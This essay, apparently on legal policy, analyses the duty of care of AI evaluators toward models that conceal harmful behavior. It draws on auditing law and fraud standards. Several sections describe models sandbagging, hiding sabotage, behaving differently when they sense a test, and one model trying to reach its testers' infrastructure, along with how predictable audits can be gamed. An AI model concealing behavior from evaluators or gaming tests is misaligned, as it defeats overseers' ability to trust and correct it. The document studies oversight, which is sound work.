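If a test cost $5 (an invented figure), finding one case among 25,000 young patients would cost $125,000, which many people would consider a good price for saving someone's sight. That makes the decision appealing, but the court did not weigh the effects of false positives. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of healthy patients, it would alarm about 250 of them for every real case, and each would need further examination.

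Courts in other states mostly kept the professional standard instead of following *Helling*, and in 1975 Washington's legislature passed a statute that seemed to restore that standard there. The state's supreme court read the statute narrowly in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979). A draft had referred to the skill other professionals "practiced", and legislators changed the word to "possessed". Because doctors may possess more skill than they routinely use, the court concluded that the statute left *Helling* in force.

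The invented example assumes a 2% chance that an AI model is hiding damaging behavior, 500 times the rate of glaucoma in *Helling*. But the follow-up would have cost $100,000 and might have found nothing. On the figures used earlier for the Hand formula, it was worth doing only if it had better than about a one-in-six chance of exposing the behavior. *Helling* therefore gives a claimant a useful argument, but only alongside evidence of how often the check works. Evaluators have much less of that evidence than an eye doctor had in 1968.

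### Whether evaluators have a custom at all

*The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* both concern customs that everyone could identify, but AI evaluation may not have such a custom. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a voluntary audit, the auditor has to plan the objective, scope and timing itself. The Canadian auditors could call several accountants who all worked in roughly the same way, whereas an AI evaluator's witnesses might disagree with each other.

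Supporters can fairly reply that a custom need not be old. Evaluators could write down their procedures, have outsiders criticize them, and then ask courts to hold them to the result. California's registration law will push some auditors toward this by requiring them to file a standard operating procedure. Until more evaluators do this, courts that deferred to their practices would let a few organizations set their own legal standard, and each would have a reason to set it low. A court would do better to treat those practices as evidence and decide for itself what was reasonable. The duty would still be limited to procedures, but it would lose much of the predictability that supporters claim for it.

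### The expectation gap

Even an evaluator that follows good procedures faces the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks a clean report means and what the evaluator checked. The customer in the invented example might read the report as a promise about the model, although the evaluator could vouch only for its three weeks of tests. Ema and colleagues list mismatched expectations about assurance among the reasons AI audits are difficult.

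Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, showed in 1993 that the gap between what the public expects of financial auditors and what it thinks they deliver has three sources. Auditors sometimes fall short of existing standards, the standards sometimes fall short of what the public can reasonably expect, and the public sometimes expects the impossible. Supporters of the first view can accept that evaluators should be liable for substandard work and still argue that impossible expectations call for clearer reports rather than a wider duty.

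But wording cannot exclude every duty. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *PlanAssure PAC v Gaelic Inns Pte Ltd* (2007), the finance manager of a pub company had delayed banking its takings, used the cash herself and covered the shortfall with later takings. The company's auditors had written in their engagement letter that nobody should rely on the audit to disclose fraud. They also cited *Kingston* and their low fee. The court held that none of these freed them from a duty to detect fraud, partly because modern auditing standards already required auditors to consider it. Auditors still had to use reasonable skill and care.

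A general disclaimer is also less informative than a specific account of what the evaluator did. The auditor in *London and General Bank* told shareholders that the value of the bank's assets depended on realization, meaning what they would sell for. According to Pixley, the court called this a truism and warned that an auditor who gives shareholders only the means of finding something out runs a serious risk of failing in its duty. An evaluator that writes "all testing has limitations" has told its readers almost nothing. Disclosing specific gaps, as California's registration law requires of auditors, would be far more useful.

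### The verdict on the invented example

Under a reasonable-procedures duty, the evaluator would probably not be liable for failing to find the sabotage. To win on that point, the customer would have to show through expert testimony that following up was already accepted practice, or persuade the court that the remarks fell within the *Kingston* exception for suspicious circumstances.

The report is easier to challenge. Even this narrow duty includes reporting results truthfully, and the remarks bear directly on how much the tests proved. If the evaluator recorded the remarks in its working notes but left them out of the clean report, a court could find a breach without deciding whether the evaluator should have searched further.

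## Second view: evaluators should search actively for concealment

People who favor an active-search duty argue that an outside evaluator adds most where the developer can't see a problem or would rather not report it. A developer can usually find open misbehavior by itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, so hidden misbehavior is a large part of what readers expect an evaluator to cover. The argument applies less to a firm that only measures how well a model writes code, because it isn't looking for sabotage, though a sandbagging model could still ruin the firm's results.

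A test that takes honesty for granted does little about this risk. Let h again be the probability that a model is hiding damaging behavior, and d the probability that the test exposes a model that is. If honest models always pass, the probability that a model which passed is hiding something is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

With h at 2%, as in the invented example, a clean result from a test that exposes only 5% of deceptive models lowers the probability of deception to 1.9%, so readers learn almost nothing on this point. A clean result from a search that exposed 30% of them would lower it to 1.4%, and from one that exposed 90%, to 0.2%. The argument for active search therefore depends on searches that work fairly well.

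The evaluator is also better placed to look for concealment than the people who rely on it. Most customers can't read the model's reasoning or question the developer's staff. If 50 of them each paid $100,000 for a check the evaluator could have done once, they would spend $5 million. The developer is even better placed to look than the evaluator, but it may be the one hiding something.

Finally, anyone who can predict a test can prepare for it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, which made its site look cleaner than it was.

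Godinot and colleagues also worked out how little cheating a predictable audit requires. Suppose an auditor checks whether a system approves two groups of people at similar rates, using 400 cases split evenly between them. A company whose gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by falsifying two answers. If the auditor secretly knows the true answers to k of the n cases, and the company falsifies m answers without being able to spot the known ones, the chance of catching it is

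1 − (1 − m/n)^k

Godinot and colleagues study companies that cheat on fairness audits. With 20 known cases, a company that gives two false answers has a 10% chance of being caught, and one that gives 20 has a 64% chance. They therefore propose making the company answer a much larger set of cases without telling it which ones count, so that it has to falsify more answers to be sure of passing. The mathematics doesn't apply directly to a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

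If this is right, looking for concealment is part of an evaluator's job, and a competent evaluator plans the search instead of waiting for something suspicious.

### How financial auditors came to look for fraud

Financial auditing has moved a long way in this direction since *Kingston*. The American standard for audits from December 1997 required auditors to plan their work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contained no material misstatement, "whether caused by error or fraud". *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, reproduces that standard. Its replacement, SAS No. 99, applied to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2002, according to a PCAOB copy.

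The PCAOB's current auditing standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, requires professional skepticism, meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. Auditors must recognize that fraud is possible "regardless of any past experience with the entity" and regardless of what they believe about the managers' honesty. In *Kingston*, Lord Justice Lopes had allowed auditors to assume that a company's trusted employees were honest. Auditors now must not assume that they are either honest or dishonest.

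The international equivalent is ISA 240, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards more than 130 jurisdictions use. Its latest version, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), requires the audit team to discuss how fraud could occur at the company. The team must consider what pressures managers face, how they could commit and conceal a fraud, and how they could override the company's controls. The PCAOB requires auditors to hold a similar discussion and record when it took place and who took part.

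ISA 240 also requires auditors to treat managers' ability to override controls as a fraud risk at every company, however trustworthy the managers seem, and to start from the presumption that a company may have misreported its revenue. In response, auditors always test individual entries in the company's books, review how earlier estimates turned out, and ask whether unusual transactions had a real business purpose.

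ISA 240 requires "an element of unpredictability" in auditors' choice of procedures. The PCAOB's examples include counting cash without warning and watching a stock count at an unexpected location. If stock looks like a fraud risk, the PCAOB suggests that auditors might open boxes, check that a stack of goods isn't hollow in the middle, and test the purity of liquids.

The 2025 revision of ISA 240 applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so the first full calendar year it covers is 2027. Much of it tightens older rules. According to an IAASB fact sheet, auditors must now design procedures that don't favor evidence supporting the managers' account, and must find out how the company handles whistleblowers. Before finishing, they must check whether their assessment of the fraud risks still holds. The IAASB also deleted wording that it thought could weaken skepticism.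 National bodies are making similar changes. The FRC's new version of *ISA (UK) 240* has the same starting date, and the American Institute of CPAs approved a new fraud standard in August 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*).

Both sets of rules still make managers responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor gives reasonable assurance, which falls short of certainty. The PCAOB accepts that auditors aren't trained to authenticate documents and rarely do, and that people who collude can make false evidence look persuasive. The IAASB adds that fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can manipulate records and override controls. A properly conducted audit can therefore miss a major fraud. But under ISA 240 these limits don't justify accepting unpersuasive evidence,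 and the 2025 revision describes them separately from the auditor's duties so that nobody reads them as an exception to those duties.

### The Colonial Bank case

An American court enforced these duties after the failure of Colonial Bank in Alabama. Colonial lent money to mortgage companies, which were supposed to repay it after selling their loans to investors. The largest of these companies, Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, failed to repay, and between 2002 and 2009 it worked with several Colonial employees to hide the shortfall. The fraud had grown to $2.3 billion when it was discovered, according to *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup*, by the lawyers Deitch and Skibell. CFO magazine reported that PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had given the bank's parent company clean audits for years, although the collateral for much of the lending did not exist.

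The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and took over the failed bank, sued PwC for negligence. On December 28, 2017, Judge Barbara Rothstein held PwC liable. She found that it had violated auditing standards because it "did not design its audits to detect fraud". PwC's witnesses accepted at trial that it had a duty to do this, and its partners and staff had admitted in earlier testimony that it had not.

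PwC never inspected the mortgage documents that were supposed to secure the bank's money, and it overlooked transaction dates that made no sense. One of its auditors said that understanding certain transactions was "above his paygrade". PwC assigned a college intern to evaluate those transactions, a $589 million asset, and the intern decided that nobody needed to inspect the collateral.

PwC argued that the fraudsters would simply have forged any documents it asked for. The judge, Rothstein, replied that nobody would ever know, but one of the main conspirators had testified that if PwC had asked for even ten loan files, "[t]he jig would be up." Another accounting firm that did the bank's internal audits, state and federal regulators, and a third firm that did a forensic audit after Colonial became suspicious had also missed the fraud. Missing it therefore didn't prove carelessness, and Rothstein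 relied on what PwC had not done. ACCA (2018), an accountancy body, noted that she ruled against PwC even though the fraudsters had misled its auditors.

In July 2018 Rothstein ordered PwC to pay $625.3 million (Carrier Management, 2018). PwC planned to appeal. It complained, in remarks quoted by Legal Newsline, that the FDIC had won only because of an earlier "novel ruling", which stopped PwC from using the bank employees' part in the fraud as a defense. PwC and the FDIC settled in March 2019 for $335 million, a little over half the award (FDIC, 2019). Martin Gruenberg, a member of the FDIC's board, voted against the settlement because PwC had not admitted liability in writing, as he explained in *Dissent from Settlement with PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP for Accounting Malpractice at Colonial Bank* (2019).

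Colonial is good evidence that a court can judge whether a professional searched properly, which supporters of the narrower duty doubt. It is weaker evidence that evaluators already owe a duty to search. Accountants had written down their own duty years before, and PwC did not dispute that it owed the bank reasonable care, so Rothstein did not need to decide whether auditors in general should look for fraud. AI evaluators have no equivalent written rules. The case would matter much more if a court read the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois Act as a reference to the accountants' rules.

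### What an active search would consist of

The accountants' requirements translate fairly well into evaluation work:

| Financial auditors must | An AI evaluator would |
|---|---|
| Keep a questioning mind about managers' honesty | Check the developer's important claims, and not take a model's good conduct in tests as proof of how it behaves elsewhere |
| Discuss how fraud could occur | List, before testing, what the model or the developer might hide and how that would distort the results |
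| Presume certain risks | Assume that the model may recognize tests and that managers can override safeguards |
| Choose some procedures unpredictably | Vary the test conditions, and keep some tests from the developer until they run |
| Avoid favoring evidence that supports the managers | Compare tests with real use, study the model's internals, and interview staff |
| Reconsider the evidence before signing | Ask whether the results would have looked much the same if something were hidden |

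The presumption about tests, which Apollo Research already recommends, would change current practice the most. If it became a legal duty, evaluators would have to ask how far their results applied to ordinary use even if the model had not remarked on being tested.

Comparing tests with real use is difficult because the developer holds the records, which may contain customers' private data. Before release there are no customers, though an evaluator could sometimes look at how the model behaved when the developer's own staff used it. Interviews are easier to arrange. ISA 240 requires auditors to investigate when people at a company give inconsistent answers. An evaluator could look for similar inconsistencies by putting the same questions separately to the engineers who run a monitoring system and the managers who describe it.

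An evaluator's ability to search for concealment depends largely on access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews match the level of assurance they intend to give. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope of their work as problems emerge, which an evaluator can't do if the contract fixes every test in advance.

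An active-search duty couldn't sensibly require an evaluator to study model internals that the developer won't share. But the duty would achieve little if a developer could cancel it by refusing access. Under ISA 240, an auditor that can't get enough evidence to decide whether fraud has materially distorted the accounts must consider what this means for its opinion. Similarly, an AI evaluator would have to ask for access, report any refusal, and withhold a clean report if the gap in evidence was serious enough.

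### Where the search stops

The Hand formula can set a stopping point for a search that critics say has no natural end, because each check that finds nothing makes it less likely that there is anything to find. The earlier invented example, in which a check costs $100,000, can illustrate this if we assume that each new check has a 30% chance of exposing hidden behavior that the previous ones missed.

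| Check | Probability of hidden behavior beforehand | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | $180,000 |
| 2 | 1.4% | $127,000 |
| 3 | 1.0% | $89,000 |

The evaluator should do only two checks, because a third would cost more than it is worth. The two checks would add $200,000 to a $400,000 job, which is a large but limited expense. If the checks tended to miss the same deception, later ones would be worth less and the evaluator could stop sooner.

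Nobody knows the precise values of h and d, and critics can fairly say that a customer's expert would argue for higher ones after a loss. Accountants address this problem by requiring auditors to document their discussion of how fraud could occur, the risks they identified and what they did about them. If an evaluator had written down why it stopped after two checks, the court would have evidence from before anyone knew about the loss. The record would also reveal if an evaluator had no plan, as the testimony of PwC's staff did.

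A legislature could instead set how far evaluators must search by listing compulsory checks. Evaluators would know exactly what they owed, but a dishonest developer could prepare for a published list. The list might also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully. ISA 240's combination of compulsory and unpredictable checks seems a better model.

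### Known frauds and unknown deceptions

A more serious objection is that accountants know what to look for. The PCAOB can list typical signs of a fraudulent bookkeeping entry, such as a round number, a rarely used account, or an author who doesn't normally make entries. Evaluators have far fewer confirmed cases of model deception to learn from, and the next case may look different. A duty to search for something that nobody can describe might be impossible to carry out or enforce.

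Supporters can reply that auditors' duties already extend beyond familiar frauds. ISA 240 presumes that managers may override controls, on the grounds that they can do so in unpredictable ways. *PwC Can't Duck FDIC Negligence Claims Over $899M Fraud* (Salvatore, 2014) reports that in July 2014, at an early stage of the Colonial case, a federal judge in Alabama refused to dismiss the claims against PwC. The judge held that the FDIC did not need to show that the form of the fraud could have been anticipated. Some checks also work without a theory of the deception. If a model writes sound code in tests and faulty code for customers, the difference is worth investigating whatever caused it.

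These replies are only partly convincing. A financial auditor can often check the books against something outside the managers' control, such as cash in a bank or goods in a warehouse, and in Colonial, checking ten loan files might have been enough. Evaluators have nothing as reliable to check a model against. Its internals provide some evidence, but researchers can only partly interpret them and are still studying how often any of these methods exposes concealment.

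The objection is much weaker when the developer, rather than the model, deceives the evaluator. Companies hide incidents, misdescribe controls and coach their staff in ways that an experienced auditor would recognize. A court could reasonably expect evaluators to search for that kind of deception now, but require them to search for deception by models only with methods that competent evaluators knew about at the time of the evaluation.

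### The invented example under this duty

The evaluator planned no check for whether the model behaved differently outside the tests, so it would probably have breached a duty to search actively even if the model had never remarked on being tested. It could not inspect the model's internals, but it could query the model and read its reasoning, so it could have varied the conditions and compared the results. The remarks make the evaluator's position worse because they were specific evidence of the problem and it ignored them. To defend itself, the evaluator would have to show that the available checks were too unreliable to be worth running.

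The customer could still lose on causation. On the invented figures, the two checks together would have had a 51% chance of exposing the sabotage, and the chance that somebody would then have acted in time was 50%. Proper care would therefore have had about a 26% chance of preventing the loss, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. If the developer's emails showed that it would certainly have delayed the release, the chance would rise to 51%, and the customer would narrowly succeed.

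## Third view: the duty should grow with warning signs and with what the report claims

An active-search duty adds cost to every job, even when nothing looks wrong and the evaluator claims very little. Supporters of an intermediate view want to avoid most of that cost. They think ordinary procedures are enough until the evaluator meets a warning sign or claims more confidence than those procedures can support. The evaluator must then, they say, investigate further, qualify its report or withdraw.

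Warning signs and the report's claims separately increase the evaluator's duty. The evaluator can avoid the increase that comes from claims by claiming less, but it mostly can't control which warning signs it comes across. Claiming less also doesn't remove the duty created by a warning sign, because even a modest report can mislead readers if it leaves one out.

The suspicion trigger comes from the exception in *Kingston*, which an English judge applied in *Re Thomas Gerrard & Son* (1968). The managing director had inflated the stock and altered suppliers' invoices. The auditors noticed the alterations, asked him about them and accepted his explanation. The judge held them liable because the altered invoices should have prompted them to check with the suppliers. An AI evaluator that asked a developer about a strange result and accepted the answer without checking it would be in a similar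 position.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already match their work to the confidence they express. For subjects other than past financial accounts, they use an international standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reproduces (2022). *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes the standard as suitable for a broad range of subjects, so it could presumably cover a developer's safety claims too.

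ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains the two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000, neither of which gives certainty. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and can then state a positive conclusion, such as "the developer followed its safety policy". For limited assurance, the practitioner gathers less evidence and states a negative conclusion, such as "we found nothing to suggest that the developer broke its safety policy".

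ISAE 3000 also requires a practitioner giving limited assurance to investigate further if they learn of something that suggests a material misstatement, until they can dismiss or confirm the concern. If they can't get enough evidence, they must qualify their conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows. This is very close to the third view, because a low level of assurance reduces the work the practitioner starts with but doesn't excuse them from responding to what they find.

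Small differences in wording can greatly change what an evaluator promises. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model carried little risk of sabotage. Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. An evaluator would need much more evidence to endorse the second claim than the first, because it would be vouching that the assessment would probably have detected hidden goals, not just reporting what it found.

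Many safety claims are too vague for this approach to work well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. An evaluator could reasonably give assurance that a developer followed its release procedure, because the procedure gives the evaluator a standard to check against, but there is no comparable standard yet for the claim that a model is not deceptive.

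### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it takes on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, and a little internal information | Most of what the company tells it | Achievable now |
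| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, incident records, and staff interviews across several functions | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
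| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, and several independent audit teams | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on significant investment starting soon. Level 2 also needed investment, in standard methods and in ways to protect developers' secrets. Since then, METR has gained employee-like access at Anthropic, which wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. METR's access goes well beyond level 1, but a level 2 assessment also requires the auditor to rely mainly on direct evidence gathered over months and to check that the model it examined is the one in use.

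Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

In their view, a level 1 audit can't detect any intentional concealment. Under the third view, an evaluator that plainly states this limit in its report has promised nothing about concealment and has no duty to plan a search for it. If the same evaluator wrote that the developer had disclosed every serious incident, it would be claiming more than even a level 2 audit could establish, since a level 2 auditor can still miss long-running concealment.

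The levels are mostly about trust in the company, so they fit deception by models less well. Level 2 auditors do investigate sandbagging, with help from access to the model's internals. But even level 3 auditors could miss a deceptive model because of unknown weaknesses in developers' alignment methods. A court could treat the levels as a guide to how closely an auditor should have checked the developer, but would need other evidence about tests of the model.

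### What counts as a warning sign

A useful warning sign is much more common when something is hidden than when nothing is. Let h again be the probability that a model is hiding damaging behavior. If the sign appears in a share p of models that are hiding something and a share q of models that aren't, seeing it changes the probability to

hp / [hp + (1 − h)q]

Suppose h is 2%, and every deceptive model remarks on being tested, but so do 90% of honest ones. A remark then raises the probability only to 2.2%. Now suppose an unexplained difference between test results and ordinary use appears with half of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. That sign raises the probability to 17%. (All these figures are invented.)

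In the earlier Hand formula example, a $100,000 follow-up with a 10% chance of exposing hidden behavior was worth $60,000, so the evaluator could reasonably skip it. The common remark would raise that value to about $67,000, which is still less than the follow-up costs. The unexplained difference would raise it to about $508,000, and skipping the follow-up would then be careless.

Most plausible signs have innocent explanations, which a competent evaluator would check first:

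| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Reasonable first step |
|---|---|---|
| The model remarks that it may be under test | Capable models often recognize tests | Read the remarks and see whether they affect what the model does |
| Behavior differs between tests and use | Users give it different tasks, or the developer changed its settings | Repeat the tests on the version in use |
| The developer can't account for some of its computing power | Poor records | Ask for evidence of what was running |
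| The developer refuses access | Security or customers' privacy | Ask for the reason and propose a safer form of access |
| The developer redacts documents | Trade secrets | Ask to read the originals on the developer's premises |
| Staff complain about safety | A misunderstanding or a personal dispute | Interview colleagues separately |

Refusals of access deserve particular attention because the developer chooses to make them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company doesn't adequately justify a refusal, as financial auditing standards already allow. They also think unexplained computing use could indicate an attempt to mislead auditors, although it may only show that the company doesn't understand its own activities.

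An evaluator has more cause to worry about a redaction if it hasn't seen the original. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had already seen the material, so the redactions gave it no reason to suspect concealment. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing parts.

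Cheating on tests is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Such open misconduct doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything else, but it does show that the model will break rules to finish a task, which is reason enough to check whether it also breaks them less visibly.

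### An evaluator that declined to give an assessment

Apollo Research faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Its preliminary testing found no instances of egregious misalignment, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). Apollo could have issued a clean report on that basis, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also describes the episode.

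Apollo did what the third view requires, which suggests that the duty is practical. But withdrawal protects other people only if they hear about it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the episode appeared as a procedural footnote when it should have been "a flashing alarm". The episode was at least public, but Brundage and colleagues note that the public sometimes doesn't learn which outside evaluators a developer used. A developer could therefore lose one evaluator and quietly hire another. Evaluators with a duty to withdraw would also need the right to disclose that they had withdrawn.

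### Is the warning sign always present?

The main difficulty for this view is that models other than Opus 4.6 also remark on being tested. If evaluators must investigate whenever a model suspects a test, and most frontier models often suspect one, they must investigate on nearly every job, and the third view becomes an active-search duty in practice.

Supporters can correctly reply that a remark many models make is hardly evidence that a particular model is hiding something, but awareness of being tested also makes ordinary tests less informative. If it cuts the chance that a test exposes a deceptive model from 30% to 5%, then on the figures used for the second view, readers learn almost nothing from a clean result. The evaluator may therefore have good reason not to rely on the result even if it has no special reason to suspect this model. It should qualify its report, which takes almost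 no effort, and investigate only if it wants to claim more. But if every report contains the same qualification, readers will soon ignore it.

A better reply is to ask whether awareness of being tested changes what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it. A model that recognizes every test but behaves as it would outside one doesn't distort the results.

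The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. When researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested, it became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar experiments whose effects varied in size and direction between models. It also cites work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, where adding or removing the remarks had at most small effects on the answers. An evaluator can't assume that awareness is harmless or harmful without testing the model in question.

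The easiest way to do that testing is to compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model that doesn't mention it may be just as aware. Heidari and colleagues trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six open-weight models. It distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance, but its scores barely correlated with the models' statements about being tested. Suppressing the awareness gives a stronger comparison but requires deeper access to the model.

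Supporters who give this reply therefore accept part of the objection, since an active-search duty would require the same check. The third view would still require less, because evaluators would investigate one defined question instead of searching generally. Supporters could also limit the trigger to rarer and more worrying remarks, such as a model writing that it should behave well because someone is watching. Heidari and colleagues scored this kind of strategic adaptation separately and found it in at most 0.2% of any model's responses. The models they tested were fairly small, so evaluators would need to establish what rate is normal for frontier models.

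The objection mostly succeeds for evaluators who report on whether a model is deceptive, because they have to deal with awareness on every job. The third view remains distinct for an auditor checking whether a developer follows its release policy, because that auditor may finish an audit without seeing anything suspicious.

### Promising little and noticing less

An evaluator worried about liability has a reason to choose the lowest level of assurance and the weakest wording. The developer may not mind, because it can still advertise that outsiders tested its model. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

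Still, a modest claim is better than an inflated one if readers can tell it is modest. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of Anthropic's risk report "relatively lightweight" and said it rested on one document, so nobody should mistake it for a full audit. Legislators or large customers that want more can require a minimum level of scrutiny.

A harder problem to fix is that if knowing about a warning sign creates a duty, evaluators have an incentive to leave transcripts unread. Courts can ask what a competent evaluator would have noticed, but that helps only if evaluators ordinarily check for warning signs. Ordinary procedures should at least include reading a sample of transcripts and scanning the rest automatically. AISI built such a scanner to find cheating, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and used known examples to estimate how much it missed. An evaluator that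 agreed by contract not to see a model's reasoning should also have to disclose that agreement.

Under the third view, the evaluator owes the least when the model hides its deception best, because even a diligent evaluator will find no warning sign if the model gives none. This is a more serious weakness than the trigger being met too often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A duty to actively search for deception avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a warning sign.

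### The invented example under this duty

The evaluator's fee, three weeks of work and limited access all correspond to level 1. In its clean report, the evaluator said only that it had found no evidence of misbehavior, so the promise trigger probably doesn't apply.

If the model's remarks merely noted that a task looked like a test, the evaluator didn't have to open a full investigation, but it did have to check whether the remarks affected the model's behavior or tell readers about them. If it did neither, it probably breached its duty, though a specific sentence in the report might have been enough to satisfy it. If the model had written that it should avoid sabotage while under test, the evaluator should have investigated or refused to issue a clean report.

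If the breach lies in the report, the customer would have to prove that a warning would have led someone to prevent the loss, perhaps because the customer's own engineers would have reviewed the model's code. It wouldn't have to prove that a search would have exposed the sabotage. A court would doubt that a warning would have made a difference if the customer had already bought other models whose reports carried the same warning.

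## Fourth view: replace the negligence test

The three duties considered so far all require a court to decide whether the evaluator was careful enough. Two opposite proposals are meant to avoid that question. One would make evaluators pay for losses from deception they missed, however careful they were. The other would drop most private lawsuits against evaluators and let a public body decide who may evaluate AI systems and how.

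### Gatekeepers

Proposals for strict liability mostly come from writing about gatekeepers, outsiders who can stop a company's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The usual example is a financial auditor. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but did not commit. He answered, roughly, that it should when penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough, gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to prevent the misconduct, and they can detect and stop it reliably at a reasonable cost.

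AI evaluators don't meet the last condition well. They can't yet detect hidden misbehavior reliably, and a developer can usually release its model whatever they conclude. But an evaluator can withhold a clean report, which matters if customers or insurers insist on one.

Scholars long expected reputation to keep gatekeepers honest, because an auditor with many clients has more to lose than to gain by helping one of them cheat. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replies that reputation is an asset like any other that a firm may rationally use up when that is profitable. Langenbucher thinks this is a particular danger with new AI evaluators, which have little reputation to lose and can win clients by giving overly positive certificates.

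Strict liability is attractive because it would give evaluators a financial reason to be accurate without requiring a court to define reasonable care, which is very difficult in this field. An evaluator that had to pay for every deception it missed would also have a reason to invent better checks than those known to expert witnesses.

### The cost per job

Suppose 1% of models like the one in the invented example conceal a $60 million harm, which is half the rate assumed earlier. Suppose also that the evaluator adds a $100,000 check that exposes 30% of these deceptions, so it still misses 70%. Its expected liability on each job is

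0.01 × 0.7 × $60 million = $420,000

This is more than its $400,000 fee. To break even, it would have to charge about $920,000 to cover the original fee, the check and the expected liability. It would also need insurance or a lot of capital, because one $60 million claim equals the original fees from 150 jobs.

The evaluator would want to run the check, which cuts its expected liability by $180,000. But the check is worth less than that to customers. If developers acted in time on only half of the findings, it would prevent $90,000 of expected losses, which is less than the check costs. The evaluator escapes liability by reporting the problem, even if nobody fixes it. It could escape liability for even less money by never issuing a clean report. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists among the known flaws of such rules that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than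 to prevent wrongdoing.

### Two ways to cap it

Even the main supporters of strict liability for gatekeepers want limits on it. Partnoy calls the unlimited version "draconian" and expects it would make gatekeeping unprofitable. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy 2001) proposes making gatekeepers strictly liable for any securities fraud damages their client paid, even if they had investigated properly. They could limit their share to a percentage disclosed in advance, subject to a legal minimum.

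John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, also favored strict liability but criticized this version. He proposed capping a gatekeeper's liability at some multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Both schemes concern fraud on investors, but they are easy to apply to the invented example. The table assumes that the evaluator did no other work for the developer, that the developer paid for the whole loss, and that the minimum percentage was 5%.

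| Rule | Most the evaluator would owe | Expected liability per job, with the check | Amount the check saves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $60 million | $420,000 | $180,000 |
| Ten times the fee | $4 million | $28,000 | $12,000 |
| 5% of the developer's liability | $3 million | $21,000 | $9,000 |

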